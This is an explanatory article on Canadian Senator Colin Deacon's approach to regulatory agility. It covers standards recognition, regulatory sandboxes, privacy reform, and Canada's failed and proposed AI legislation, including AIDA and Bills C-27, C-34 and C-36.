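# Senator Colin Deacon on AI regulation and Canadian competitiveness

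## Who is Colin Deacon, and what is Canada's dispute over AI rules about?

Colin Deacon is a Canadian senator from Nova Scotia and a former technology entrepreneur. He argues that slow, rigid regulation harms the public as well as Canadian companies, and that governments could update their rules much faster without protecting people any less. He applies this argument to privacy, competition, government purchasing and artificial intelligence. His recorded statements on AI are few and mostly short, so any description of his position on it has to draw on his statements about regulation in general.

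Deacon has joined a dispute over whether Canada needs a law specifically for AI and, if so, how much of it Parliament should settle in advance. The federal government's only attempt at one was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which it introduced in 2022 but Parliament never passed. Business executives thought AIDA was too vague, while rights advocates thought it was too narrow and too weakly enforced. As of December 2026, Canada still has no general AI law.

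### Career and role in the Senate

From 1997 to 2006, Deacon was chief executive of SpellRead, a reading programme that trained Canadian and American teachers to teach reading. He later founded and ran BlueLight Analytics, which sells technical products to dentists, dental manufacturers and researchers. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, named him to the Senate in June 2018 through an open application process in which an independent board recommends candidates. Deacon belongs to no party caucus. He sat with the Independent Senators Group until July 2023, then moved to the Canadian Senators Group.

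Most of his committee work has been on banking, commerce and the economy, and on agriculture and forestry; he has been deputy chair of both committees. In 2023 he helped found the Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology, an informal all-party group. Tech Newsday's *A conversation with Senator Colin Deacon* (2024) gives a fair picture of his interests. In the outlet's summary of the interview, he blames weak competition and poor protection of intellectual property for Canada's low productivity growth, wants Canadians to control their own data, and wants government purchasing to support small firms. The summary contains little about AI regulation itself, apart from a brief call for a more agile system that uses standards and "digital sandboxes".

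To become law, a federal bill must pass both the elected House of Commons and the appointed Senate in the same words. Senators can debate it, question witnesses in committee, move amendments and vote. They can also introduce their own bills, provided these do not raise taxes or spend public money. But they cannot make the Commons accept an amendment or bring down a government, and because they are unelected, they seldom insist on changes the Commons has rejected. Their main advantage is that they may serve until they are 75, so Deacon, who turned 67 in November 2026, could stay until 2034.

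Bill C-22, for example, deals with "lawful access", meaning access by police and security agencies to electronic communications. It would require service providers to keep metadata, which is information about a call or message, such as the cell tower that handled it, not its content. In November 2026, Deacon moved an amendment in the Senate's national security committee to limit this requirement to metadata that providers already collect. The committee voted it down. The next day he asked to reopen the question because colleagues had told him that a rushed process had kept them from fully understanding his arguments. The vote was tied six to six, so his motion failed.

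The law professor Michael Geist, a critic of the bill, reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) that the committee considered 19 amendments and passed 11, eight of them with the government's support. Three passed over the objection of the bill's sponsor. The full Senate then passed the bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6 and returned it to the Commons with changes that Geist calls modest in *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026). A senator can therefore alter a bill, but it is much harder to do so on a point the government regards as central.

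### Statutes and regulations

Much of the Canadian dispute over AI rules concerns regulations. A statute is a law that Parliament passes and that only another act of Parliament can change. A regulation is a rule that cabinet, a minister or an agency makes under a power granted by a statute. It is equally binding, but neither chamber of Parliament has to approve it.

A government can therefore write all the detail into the bill, or pass a short statute with general duties and leave the definitions, thresholds and procedures for later. The second option appeals to anyone worried about outdated rules, because ministers can revise a definition without a new bill. But it also means that legislators vote on the law, and companies plan for it, before its main terms are set.

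The gain in speed from moving detail out of statutes and into regulations is also smaller than it looks, because making regulations in Canada can be as slow as passing legislation. *Years of Uncertainty* (Geist, 2026) reports from the Senate debate that the government may need years to make the regulations that would put Bill C-22 fully into effect. Senators were voting without knowing which companies the law would cover, what those companies would have to build or what it would cost. Geist sees the same habit of leaving detail to regulations across the government's digital bills, from privacy to social media.

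### Bill C-27 and the failure of AIDA

François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. It was mainly a privacy bill. Its first part would have replaced the privacy rules in PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for the private sector, its second would have created a tribunal for privacy cases, and its third was AIDA. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, so the government had drafted AIDA before most people had used a generative AI system, and much of the argument over the bill came later.

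AIDA would have required developers of "high-impact" AI systems to reduce the risks of harm and biased output. It defined harm as damage to an individual's physical or psychological well-being or economic interests. A new AI and data commissioner would have enforced the act, with fines of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of a firm's global revenue, according to Hemmadi (2023) in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work*.

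The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, although the rest of the bill depended on that term. In 2022, a startup selling software that ranks job applicants could not tell from AIDA whether the act applied to it. Startup founders and corporate executives said that this uncertainty could stifle innovation, even though the government had promised to consult them on the regulations. In September 2023 Champagne told the Commons industry committee that he would amend the bill. His amendments would have named the classes of systems covered, including tools used by police, employers, health-care providers and courts, so the startup would probably have known whether the act applied to it.

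They did much less for the rights advocates, whose objections went beyond the missing definition. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, pointed out that an AI tool can affect a whole community even when it is hard to show how any one person was hurt. The usual example is facial recognition that misidentifies racialized people more often than others. A law built around harm to individuals may miss much of that. Other critics told Hemmadi that AIDA ignored the displacement of workers, the use of artists' work to train AI systems, and damage to democracy or the environment. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought that amendments and regulations could not fix this because the law's basic approach would remain.

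Enforcement was also disputed. The new commissioner would have worked within the innovation department and answered to its minister, and both had a mandate to promote the Canadian AI industry. A senior official replied that the commissioners of competition and patents have similar ties to the department, and that the arrangement would keep the enforcer close to policy work on a changing technology. The precedents show that such an arrangement is ordinary in Ottawa, but they do not resolve the concern about making one minister responsible for both promoting an industry and policing it.

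The two sides also disagreed about consultation. Ana Brandusescu, who studies AI governance at McGill University, said there had been "zero public consultation" before AIDA appeared. Champagne said officials had held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 with business leaders, academics and civil society. Both may have been right, because those meetings took place after the bill reached Parliament.

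Bill C-27, which included AIDA, never passed. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, and government bills that have not passed by then lapse, or "die on the Order Paper". The Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, the date that the law firm Gowling WLG gives for the end of Bill C-27. Some accounts give a later date. *Finding the balance* (2026), from the law firm Osler, says AIDA died when Parliament dissolved, but the bill had already lapsed by the dissolution in March, before the general election. Parliament had been due to return on 24 March, which may be why prorogation itself is sometimes dated to March.

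Bill C-27 died in the Commons before reaching the Senate, so Deacon never had the chance to amend AIDA or vote on it.

### Canadian law in late 2026

Canada has no general AI law, but existing laws apply to AI. PIPEDA governs the commercial use of personal information, and human rights law prohibits discrimination by employers and lenders, whether or not an algorithm is involved. According to Osler, Quebec also gives people a right to have a human review certain fully automated decisions, and Ontario has required employers since January 2026 to disclose their use of AI in screening job applicants.

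The Government of Canada set out its current plans on 4 June 2026 in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled "AI for All". The government promises new privacy and online safety laws, $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a certification programme to help buyers identify trustworthy AI products, and renewed funding for work on AI standards. The strategy contains no successor to AIDA. The law firm Miller Thomson reads it as confirming that the government is not considering comprehensive AI legislation for now. Lawyers who spoke to Mach for *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026) also expected safeguards to be spread over several laws.

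According to the strategy, only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the government wants 60 per cent by 2034. Among small and medium-sized firms the share is about 8 per cent, against 18 per cent in France and 26 per cent in Germany. The government attributes this to low literacy and low trust. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI systems. The government therefore presents protection as a condition of adoption. Someone more worried about regulation could argue that uncertainty over future rules holds firms back. These figures don't show which explanation is right, but Canada fell behind without any AI statute in force, so the burden of complying with one cannot be the cause.

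Two bills from June 2026 now contain most of Canada's proposed AI rules. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, is best known for its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but it would also regulate AI chatbots. Providers would have to act "responsibly", reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, calls the bill an important first step but says its effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out.

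The bill again leaves out many of those details. Platforms could earn an exemption from the ban on children's accounts, but as Geist (2026) points out in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the bill has no criteria for granting one and relies on a Digital Safety Commission that does not exist. One opposition member told the Commons that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. The bill went to a Commons committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November.

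Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, is the third attempt since 2020 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, protect children's data and give people rights against automated decision-making, with fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue. It contains no AI legislation like AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Parliament's record showed no second-reading debate by late August, but in October Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, counted privacy reform among the subjects under debate. Even if the bill passes, Geist estimates that it would take effect only around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). That would be ten years after the first of the three bills and almost thirty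 after PIPEDA came into force.

The dispute over regulators' independence has also returned. Bill C-36 would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the independent Privacy Commissioner to the planned Digital Safety Commission. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, objects on its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to the minister for AI, whose job includes attracting AI investors to Canada. Critics made nearly the same complaint about AIDA's commissioner in 2023.

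Calls for a single AI law have continued. In an interim report in June 2026, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology urged the government to develop a comprehensive legal framework for AI, with testing before deployment and an independent regulator. Osler, taking the business side's view, argues that the government should enforce existing laws first, let bodies such as Health Canada and Transport Canada handle AI in their own fields, and hold a general "backstop" law in reserve for serious harms that nobody foresaw. The Senate committee also asked for a "flexible, agile approach". Deacon uses similar language, but he is not a member of that committee and is not on its list of other senators who took part in the study.

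## How does he think regulation can keep up with technology?

In *Stagnant regulations impair innovation and economic growth*, published in the Ottawa newspaper The Hill Times on 1 February 2023, Deacon starts from a problem he calls "regulatory stagnation". Technologies, products and business models change quickly but the rules for them do not, so a rule can stop protecting people even if nobody weakens it. He says this gap creates risks for the public as well as for the economy.

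Deacon wants the federal government to revise its rules continuously, in every department. Keeping an old rule can do harm, but he rejects the usual remedy, deregulation, because removing a rule can also leave people with unsafe products, poor services or hazardous conditions.

Deacon leaves out the cost of revising rules. A company that has just paid to comply with one version of a rule may not welcome the next, and uncertainty about future rules was one of businesses' main complaints about AIDA. In a statement in the Senate of Canada's *Regulatory Innovation* (2025), Deacon calls regulatory certainty "key" to attracting investment. He does not say how often a rule could change before the changes became a burden.

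### How stagnant are Canada's rules?

Deacon's article relies on two international comparisons. Canada ranked 35th on regulatory burden among the 38 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In the Global Innovation Index, it was the only G7 country whose innovation output was low for what it invested.

Both figures are now old and don't show Canada's current position. The copy of *Our regulatory stagnation is killing innovation* (The Hill Times, 2023) on Deacon's website links to the 2022 edition of the index. The OECD ranking probably uses data from 2018, since the OECD figures he had cited in the Senate some months earlier were from that year. But the OECD was still critical in 2025, when its survey of the Canadian economy found "numerous policy and regulatory barriers to competition", as Deacon told the Senate in *Speech from the Throne* (2025).

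A bigger difficulty is that burden differs from stagnation, since a country could have a few rules that are all obsolete or many that it revised last year. Deacon made a more relevant comparison in April 2022, when the Senate was debating Bill S-6, a government bill to tidy up outdated laws. He said that Canada led the OECD in "command and control" regulations, which prescribe the steps a company must follow to reach a result, and gave the example of a law that still requires a fax machine. Such rules are especially likely to go out of date, because a new technology often changes the steps.

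In the same debate, Senator Larry Smith (2022), in *Bill Respecting Regulatory Modernization*, cited a more favourable ranking from the World Economic Forum, which put Canada 53rd of 140 countries on the burden of government regulation. Rankings cannot show how much of Canada's weak innovation comes from old rules. Deacon says only that old rules are part of the cause. In his 2025 speech, he puts much of the blame for four decades of poor productivity on governments that protected large national companies from competition.

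### The charging-station example

The article's best evidence is a single case, the federal metering law for electric vehicle charging. Until November 2022, the law allowed charging stations to bill drivers only for time, not for the electricity they received. Suppose a station charged $20 an hour and two cars each plugged in for half an hour, one drawing 50 kilowatts and the other 100. Both drivers would pay $10, but the first would receive 25 kilowatt-hours, at 40 cents each, and the second would receive 50, at 20 cents each.

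Deacon had used the example of electric-vehicle charging in June 2022, in the final Senate debate on Bill S-6, recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Bill Respecting Regulatory Modernization* (2022). He said owners of cheaper, slower-charging cars were subsidising owners of fast-charging ones. Accurate meters were in use around the world but did not meet the requirements of Measurement Canada, the federal agency responsible. The rules also discouraged landlords and condominium managers from installing chargers, even as the 2022 federal budget set aside $900 million for 50,000 more charging stations, or $18,000 each.

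The metering law was about 40 years old, but it had been out of date for only part of that time, since hardly anyone needed a public charger for most of it. The case shows that a rule can lag behind a new market and waste public money in the meantime. It is weaker evidence that the existing system cannot correct itself, because the government had changed the rule by the time Deacon's article appeared.

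### Using standards to satisfy regulations

Deacon's main solution is to let companies satisfy an existing regulation by meeting a recognised standard. A standard is a set of criteria that industry, government and others agree on outside the legislature, and products or processes can be certified as meeting it. Standards bodies can update the technical details without waiting for the government to change the regulation.

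He took the mechanism from Keith Jansa, chief executive of the Digital Governance Council, an organisation whose institute writes standards for digital technology. It would work like this:

- A standards body drafts or revises a standard.
- The minister responsible for the regulation has a panel of experts review it.
- If the minister approves, the standard goes to the Governor in Council, which in practice means cabinet, for recognition.
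- From then on, a company that meets the standard has also met the regulation, which stays on the books.

Deacon attaches two conditions. The body that writes the standard must follow the best international practice, and the standard must not reduce the public's protection. In TheFutureEconomy.ca's *How Standards will Modernize Canadian Regulatory Policy*, Jansa is more specific about drafting and would recognise standards from bodies that have accepted the World Trade Organization's code of good practice for preparing them. He cites a Canadian precedent in Health Canada, which has kept a list of recognised standards for medical devices since 2002 and updates it regularly.

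With such a power, cabinet could have recognised a charging-meter standard that other countries already used, without waiting for Measurement Canada to rewrite its own requirements. But the standard could not have overridden the metering statute.

By 2025 Deacon thought that one amendment to the Statutory Instruments Act, the general law on federal regulations, would be enough. It would let the government treat a standard as equivalent to a regulation without amending the regulation. He calls this "incorporation by reference", but Jansa uses the same term for an older practice that Jansa considers a failure. In the older practice, a regulation names a particular standard and may go on requiring it after the standards body has replaced or withdrawn it. Jansa counts more than 100 federal acts, with their regulations, that rely on outdated standards in this way, and Bill S-6 would have dealt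 with two of them.

A list of equivalent standards could become outdated in the same way if nobody maintained it, so Health Canada's regular updates matter more than the legal technique. The procedure may also not be quick, since each decision would need a panel, a minister and cabinet. Deacon doesn't estimate how long that would take.

Deacon comes close to calling for outcomes-based regulation, in which a rule fixes the result and leaves the method open, though he does not use that phrase in his main speeches and articles on the subject. In April 2022 he asked for rules that were "outcome-oriented" and not "process-controlling", and in June 2025 for an "outcome-focused" approach. His condition about public protection is similar but narrower. It requires only that people be no less safe under the standard than under the regulation, so the standard could still prescribe every step.

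The comparison is also hardest for the rules Deacon dislikes most. If a regulation requires a meter to be accurate to within 1 per cent, an expert panel can check whether a standard guarantees the same accuracy. But if a regulation requires an office to send a form by fax, the panel first has to work out whether the fax was meant to protect confidentiality, provide proof of delivery, or may have protected little at all.

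### What became of Bill S-6

Bill S-6 would have made 47 changes to 29 acts, most of them technical. One would have let the Canadian Food Inspection Agency deal with businesses electronically instead of on paper. Deacon supported the bill but joked that its title should be the "Regulatory Irritation Elimination Act", since it removed annoyances without addressing the larger problem. Besides the power to recognise standards, he wanted a national secretariat to coordinate them between Ottawa and the provinces, and a cabinet directive limiting regulations to essential requirements that don't specify a particular technology.

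The Senate passed the bill in June 2022. According to the Parliament of Canada's *S-6, An Act respecting regulatory modernization* (2022), the House of Commons took it up at second reading on only two days, more than a year apart, and sent it to committee on 19 June 2024. The committee never began work on it. Like AIDA, the bill died when Parliament prorogued in January 2025.

This supports Deacon's diagnosis better than any ranking does. He had described the changes as too widely accepted to need discussion, yet the Commons failed to pass them in two and a half years. Given that delay, he would understandably prefer a standing power that cabinet could use without a new bill each time. But Parliament would then have less say over the rules that companies actually follow.

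### Sandboxes and the 2025 budget bill

Standards work best where people already agree on good practice, but a new product may not yet have a standard to be certified against. For such products, Deacon favours regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited trials under modified rules. In the Senate of Canada's *Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology* (June 2023), he told senators that "we regulate in decades" while technologies change every month, and that sandboxes let regulators and innovators learn from one another. He credited the idea to the Senate's work on Bill S-6, although in his own two speeches on the bill he called for standards and did not mention sandboxes.

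A federal official described a current example in the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *Evidence* (2026). Canadian safety rules for locomotives assume diesel engines. In 2025 Transport Canada began a sandbox that exempted hydrogen and battery locomotives from the usual requirements so that it could learn what safety rules they need. Inspections, crew training and other supervision continued during the trial.

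Some departments could already run such trials under their own laws. GCcollab's *Regulatory Sandboxes* notes that the government promised in its 2024 budget to use them more widely. Bill C-15, the 2025 budget implementation bill, proposed giving ministers a general power to grant exemptions. The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned that the first draft would let ministers exempt any person or company from almost any federal law except the Criminal Code for up to six years. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, one MP called the proposal "a legal sinkhole" and said that other G7 countries leave sandboxes to regulators with limited powers to waive rules. The MP also read from a letter in which 43 organisations objected that laws should apply equally to everyone.

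Another MP wanted to limit sandboxes to finance. In a passage on openparliament.ca, this member blamed the deaths from contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, on an earlier provincial campaign against red tape.

The Liberals did not have a majority and needed help to move the bill. As The Logic's *Liberals, Conservatives agree on changes to budget bill's proposed regulatory sandboxes* reports, they accepted limits on the power in return for Conservative cooperation. The bill became law on 26 March 2026, and the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) contains a much narrower power than the first draft:

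| Subject | Limit in the Act |
|---|---|
| Length | Up to three years, or six with an extension |
| Sectors | Trials must aim to improve rules for clean technology or financial technology |
| Excluded laws | Fourteen acts, including the Criminal Code, the Privacy Act and the Canada Elections Act |
| Before an exemption | At least 30 days of public consultation, and approval by the President of the Treasury Board |
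| After an exemption | Publication within 30 days and a report to Parliament within 90 |

The minister must also judge that the exemption is in the public interest, that its benefits outweigh the risks and that the government has the resources to supervise the trial. Because the power is limited to certain sectors, a company with an AI tool for hospitals or for hiring generally cannot use it and would need a sandbox under some other law.

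In *Budget 2025 Implementation Bill, No. 1*, Deacon (2026) supported the bill but complained that the opposition had added red tape to the Red Tape Reduction Act, the law that contains the new power. He said that many parliamentarians had mistaken sandboxes for deregulation, and that agriculture, forestry and fisheries would now have to wait.

The critics had a better case than he acknowledges. Officials told the Senate finance committee that a minister could waive only laws within that minister's own responsibilities. That limit stops a transport minister from suspending environmental law, but under the first draft it would not have stopped an environment minister from doing so. When Senator Pierre Dalphond pressed the point, an official agreed that the list of excluded acts took real powers away from the ministers responsible for them. Deacon's argument about the sectors is stronger. Parliament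 could have kept the consultation and reporting duties, which protect the public in any industry, and still allowed trials in farming or fisheries.

Deacon's own example may still qualify for an exemption after the changes. Two weeks before the bill passed, he asked officials about using the ocean to remove carbon dioxide, a field that falls under four federal departments. Jenelle Power of the Treasury Board Secretariat replied that it might count as clean technology, and that ministers who shared responsibility for an act could jointly grant an exemption.

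Nova Scotia has tried a simpler method for the same industry. It assigned a dedicated team of engineers, hydrologists and inspectors to oversee Planetary Technologies, a company that adds alkaline material to seawater. Deacon praised the arrangement in October 2025. If it works, that would suggest that some of the delay comes from a lack of expertise and coordination, which an exemption would not fix.

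### Do sandboxes work?

In his speech on Bill C-15, Deacon calls sandboxes "well-proven" but cites no results. He has support from Britain, where regulators were early users of sandboxes. In *Closing the gap* (2022), the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee that advises the British government, recommends using them more. Its recommendation is an informed opinion based on a survey of regulators, a small literature review and its members' experience with several technologies, none of which measures what sandboxes achieve.

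The effect of a regulatory trial is difficult to measure because regulators may admit the most promising companies, which might have done well anyway. A company can also benefit from a trial, perhaps because investors take admission as a good sign, while the regulator learns very little. The important result for Deacon's argument is whether the permanent rule improves afterwards.

The new Canadian law partly does this. The minister's report to Parliament must identify provisions that the government could amend or repeal. But the report is due within 90 days of the exemption, when a trial that may last three years has barely begun. The Government of Canada's *Policy on Regulatory Sandboxes* partly makes up for this by requiring departments to collect data throughout the trial and report publicly on outcomes and next steps. Neither the law nor the policy requires the government to change the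 rule, and Parliament can leave even agreed changes untouched for years, as Bill S-6 showed.

### Who writes the standards?

Deacon has often warned that established companies influence rules for their own benefit. In April 2022, he said that their lobbyists might "saturate" the government's consultations and overpower new entrants. In 2025, he said that large companies help shape rules and then gain from paperwork that only they can afford. The same companies would probably try to influence standards committees in the same way.

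Deacon says the process for setting standards is open. An independent body, rather than a government department, brings new entrants, established companies, academics and regulators together to agree on a standard, and companies must then obtain certification. He would like government consultations to bring all the affected parties into one room in the same way. His model is the Bank of Canada's consultation on new rules for payment companies. Laurence Cooke, the founder of the payments company nanopay and normally a critic of regulators, praised it. Deacon contrasts this consultation with one by the food inspection agency, which asked Canadians about the size of diced potatoes in cans while a potato disease was costing farmers in Prince Edward Island an estimated $50 million.

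An open standards process makes it harder to settle matters in private, but it does less to offset unequal resources. A startup may be entitled to join a committee but have no one available to send. Deacon's conditions would not necessarily catch the problem either. The Regulatory Horizons Council points out that makers of compact fluorescent bulbs influenced the ban on incandescent ones, which helped their own sales and delayed LEDs. A standard could likewise follow good international practice and fully protect the public, yet favour the companies that wrote it and keep out a better product.

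Deacon already has a possible remedy in the Competition Bureau's five-step checklist for spotting regulations that restrict competition, which he asked senators to consider in 2022. He did not make a similar test a condition for recognising standards, but he could. The sandbox law has a safeguard of this kind. If a minister exempts one company, others in the same sector that meet the conditions must receive the same exemption.

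Standards bodies also have an interest in his proposal. Deacon told the Senate in 2022 that his recommendations drew on advice from standards-setting organisations, and Jansa runs one. At the finance committee in 2026, Deacon suggested that officials use Canada's national standard on sandboxes, apparently the one in *Reaffirmed National Standard Continues to Support Regulatory Innovation and Emerging Technologies*, from the Digital Governance Standards Institute, which is part of Jansa's council. The standard advises regulators on when to use a sandbox and how to evaluate it, so the suggestion was sensible. But organisations that write standards are bound to see more uses for them, so the expert panels would need members who do not depend on that work.

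It would cost money to run those panels, supervise sandboxes and keep lists of standards current. Deacon describes regulatory agility as an "exceedingly low-cost" way to make Canada more competitive, and in April 2022 he proposed paying for reform with a tiny fraction of the billions the government had announced for innovation. He did not say how much of that money would go to helping small companies take part.

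## What does he want Canada to do about AI?

Deacon wants Canada to update its privacy law urgently, take more time over an AI law, and buy more AI from Canadian companies. Until an AI law exists, he would rely on standards and supervised trials. He does not appear to have said what duties an AI law should impose.

### The emerging technology caucus

Deacon and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP from Calgary, launched the emerging technology caucus in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. After Rempel Garner spoke about ChatGPT in the Commons, colleagues from other parties had asked her about it. She proposed the group to Deacon, and MPs Anthony Housefather and Brian Masse soon joined them as co-chairs.

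The founders thought Parliament was too slow. Deacon told Hemmadi (2023), in *Rempel Garner, Deacon form multi-partisan ‘emerging tech caucus’*, that enacting a law can take years and that nobody knows what version of the technology will be in use by then. In BetaKit's *Caucus group launched to deal with emerging technology like AI, blockchain*, he estimated that Bill C-27 was about a year from passing and that its regulations would take another two or three years. On that timetable, which proved too optimistic, AIDA would have taken full effect in 2026 or 2027, four or five years after its introduction.

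The caucus had no formal powers. It could invite people to speak and suggest ideas to other parliamentarians, but unlike a parliamentary committee, it could not summon witnesses or amend bills. It planned to hear a different group of witnesses every two weeks over the summer. According to Hemmadi, at least eight senators had joined by the launch and MPs from all parties had taken part, though the founders would not name them.

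The founders disagreed about some of the remedies. In *AI is changing at warp speed. Government is crawling along behind*, Rempel Garner (2023) wanted the government to shelve AIDA, partly because regulators would have settled its main rules behind closed doors. Deacon complained about the bill's slow progress but does not seem to have called for its withdrawal. Rempel Garner had also suggested, in an article she co-wrote, that governments could pause the deployment of new AI while they set up something like the clinical trials used for drugs.

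After open letters asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, Deacon told BetaKit that a pause was not reasonable, because bad actors would carry on and "only the good guys" might stop. His argument works well against a voluntary pause, which binds only the companies that agree to it. It is weaker against Rempel Garner's idea of requiring safety tests before a product goes on sale, because a country can require them of every seller, although it would have trouble enforcing this against foreign websites.

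Later in 2023 the caucus reported on its summer meetings. Goldberg, in *Emerging technology policy*, lists five conclusions, which belong to the group and not to Deacon alone:

- Parliament needs more opportunities for members of different parties to discuss and learn about issues like AI.
- Canada can benefit from working with other countries on them.
- Standards and other tools could help to deal with AI until legislation is in force.
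- The government should look at ways to regulate AI with more agility.
- Canada should consider what other countries are doing and how it could adapt their approaches.

The third and fourth are close to Deacon's own views. But all five are cautious, and none specifies which uses of AI need rules or what the rules should require. The caucus also treated standards as a stopgap until legislation passed. The government now has no general AI bill planned, so standards would have to do far more than the caucus intended.

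Deacon gave an interview that July for *Experts are begging governments to regulate AI. Where does Canada stand?*, apparently a National Post article, which glitteryinfatuated (2023) reposted. He first said that Canadians should benefit from new technologies and not be harmed, then corrected himself to "minimize the harms, at least as best we can". The corrected goal is more realistic, but it leaves open how much harm is acceptable. His condition that a standard must not reduce the public's protection doesn't answer that question, because where AI is not yet regulated, there is nothing to compare a standard with.

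### Privacy law first, AI law later

In September 2025, AI minister Evan Solomon was preparing to revive the privacy parts of Bill C-27. In The Hill Times' *Canada remains at the 'wrong end of the data vacuum'*, Deacon said Canada should "take its time to get it right" on AI. But he considered updating PIPEDA of the utmost importance because the rules on personal data had already fallen behind the technology.

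This seems at odds with Deacon's statement two years earlier that pace was "the biggest issue." The two positions may be compatible, because Parliament is slow to correct its mistakes and a bad AI law could last for decades. Privacy is also a more familiar problem. Canada has had a private-sector privacy law for 25 years and Parliament has already studied how to replace it, while Deacon regarded AIDA as the most difficult part of Bill C-27.

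The order also makes sense because many AI systems depend on personal data. In the Senate of Canada's *Making Life More Affordable for Canadians Bill* (February 2026), Deacon described how a company might reject someone for a job or loan because of a profile full of false information, or charge two people very different prices for the same product. Rules on what data companies may collect and how people can correct it would help with both problems. He wants Canada to become the world's "most ethical provider of AI services" that rely on such data.

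Deacon sees privacy law as partly a matter of competitiveness. *We're at the wrong end of a data vacuum* (Deacon and Fay, 2023) calls for consumer trust and control to be at the centre of policy, and warns that Canada would limit its potential if it only followed other countries. When an earlier privacy bill was before Parliament in 2021, Deacon invited the competition commissioner to speak to senators first, so they could see how companies with much larger databases could disrupt markets. He also worries that the European Union may find PIPEDA inadequate by EU standards, which he says would undermine Canada's trade agreement with Europe.

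### Why does he think Bill C-27 failed?

Deacon blames "political indifference". The bill waited more than a year to reach the Commons industry committee. The Hill Times counted 40 committee meetings between September 2023 and May 2024 and three more in September 2024. The committee then scheduled no further meetings on the bill. Deacon says witnesses largely agreed on how to fix it, but that the committee's work descended into "bickering and gamesmanship". He also faults the government for withholding the text of its amendments until the witnesses had finished. They had to comment on a bill the minister had already said he would change.

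Deacon thinks the privacy reforms would certainly have passed without the bickering, but he is unsure about AIDA. Civil liberties groups had warned in 2023 that putting AI into the same bill would draw attention away from privacy. That probably helps explain why the reforms failed, but the government's previous privacy bill, introduced in 2020, also failed, and it had no AI act attached. In February 2026, Deacon also cited the difficulty of passing bills in a minority Parliament. That may explain some of the delay, but the same Parliament passed other bills, so the government's priorities still mattered.

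The Hill Times describes Deacon as the Senate sponsor of both bills, meaning the senator who introduces a bill there and guides it through debate. Neither bill left the Commons, so he cannot have done this. In a later speech on the same affordability bill, recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Making Life More Affordable for Canadians Bill* (2026), he said he had received requests to sponsor both. Those requests suggest that the government expected him to support its approach. Sponsoring Bill C-27 would also have meant guiding AIDA through the Senate.

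### Is privacy a right or a way to earn trust?

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) also wants PIPEDA updated first, but for a different reason. Tamir Israel of the CCLA told The Hill Times that privacy is a fundamental right and "not something that needs to be balanced with business objectives". He wanted Parliament to narrow or remove the exceptions in Bill C-27 that let companies use personal data without consent. He also wanted fines large enough to match what companies can earn by misusing that data.

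Deacon also speaks of data rights, consent and control, but he usually defends them by their results, such as public trust, national sovereignty and prosperity. Defending them for their own sake will often lead to the same law, since people are unlikely to trust a company that takes their data without asking.

Valuing privacy because it builds trust and treating it as a right lead to different conclusions when a company can break a privacy rule without losing trust. Suppose a bank trains a lending model on its customers' spending records without asking them. The model predicts defaults more accurately, most customers get cheaper loans, and few would mind if they found out. Parliament has a good reason to allow this if privacy matters because it builds trust, but if privacy is a right, the bank should have asked, however useful the model is.

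Deacon's emphasis on consent suggests he might side with the customers. But he has not said what should happen when consent gets in the way of a useful product, so his position doesn't answer the CCLA's objection. The objection doesn't settle every case either, because even a fundamental right needs exceptions. Hardly anyone thinks a hospital should need consent to look up an unconscious patient's allergies, for example. The disagreement is over whether a commercial benefit can ever justify an exception.

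Bill C-36, the privacy bill of June 2026, would recognise privacy as a fundamental right. According to Geist, it would also let businesses use approved codes of practice, which resemble the standards Deacon favours. OpenMedia welcomes the recognition but objects that regulators would still have to weigh privacy against other factors. Deacon does not appear to have said publicly whether the bill meets his aims.

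### What would waiting leave uncovered?

A better privacy law would address only some of the harms AI can already cause. It could help someone a lender rejected because of false data. It would do much less for a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to hurt herself, because the danger comes from what the product does rather than how the company obtained its data. When Solomon appeared before the full Senate in April 2026, Senator Chantal Petitclerc told him that AI platforms in Canada had no binding duties to protect children comparable to those in Europe (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

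Solomon answered with separate measures, including a bill against sexual deepfakes, new privacy legislation and action on online harms. The government introduced its chatbot bill, C-34, two months later. This piecemeal approach is compatible with Deacon's advice, because it lets Parliament deal with an urgent problem without first agreeing on a general AI law.

But some gaps would remain. The Senate human rights committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* covers workplace surveillance, discrimination by algorithms and the lack of meaningful ways to hold anyone accountable. Human rights law already applies to discrimination in hiring, but an applicant who never learns that software ranked the applications may have no reason to complain. The CCLA is also concerned about AI used for national security, which AIDA would have exempted even when a private company supplied the tool.

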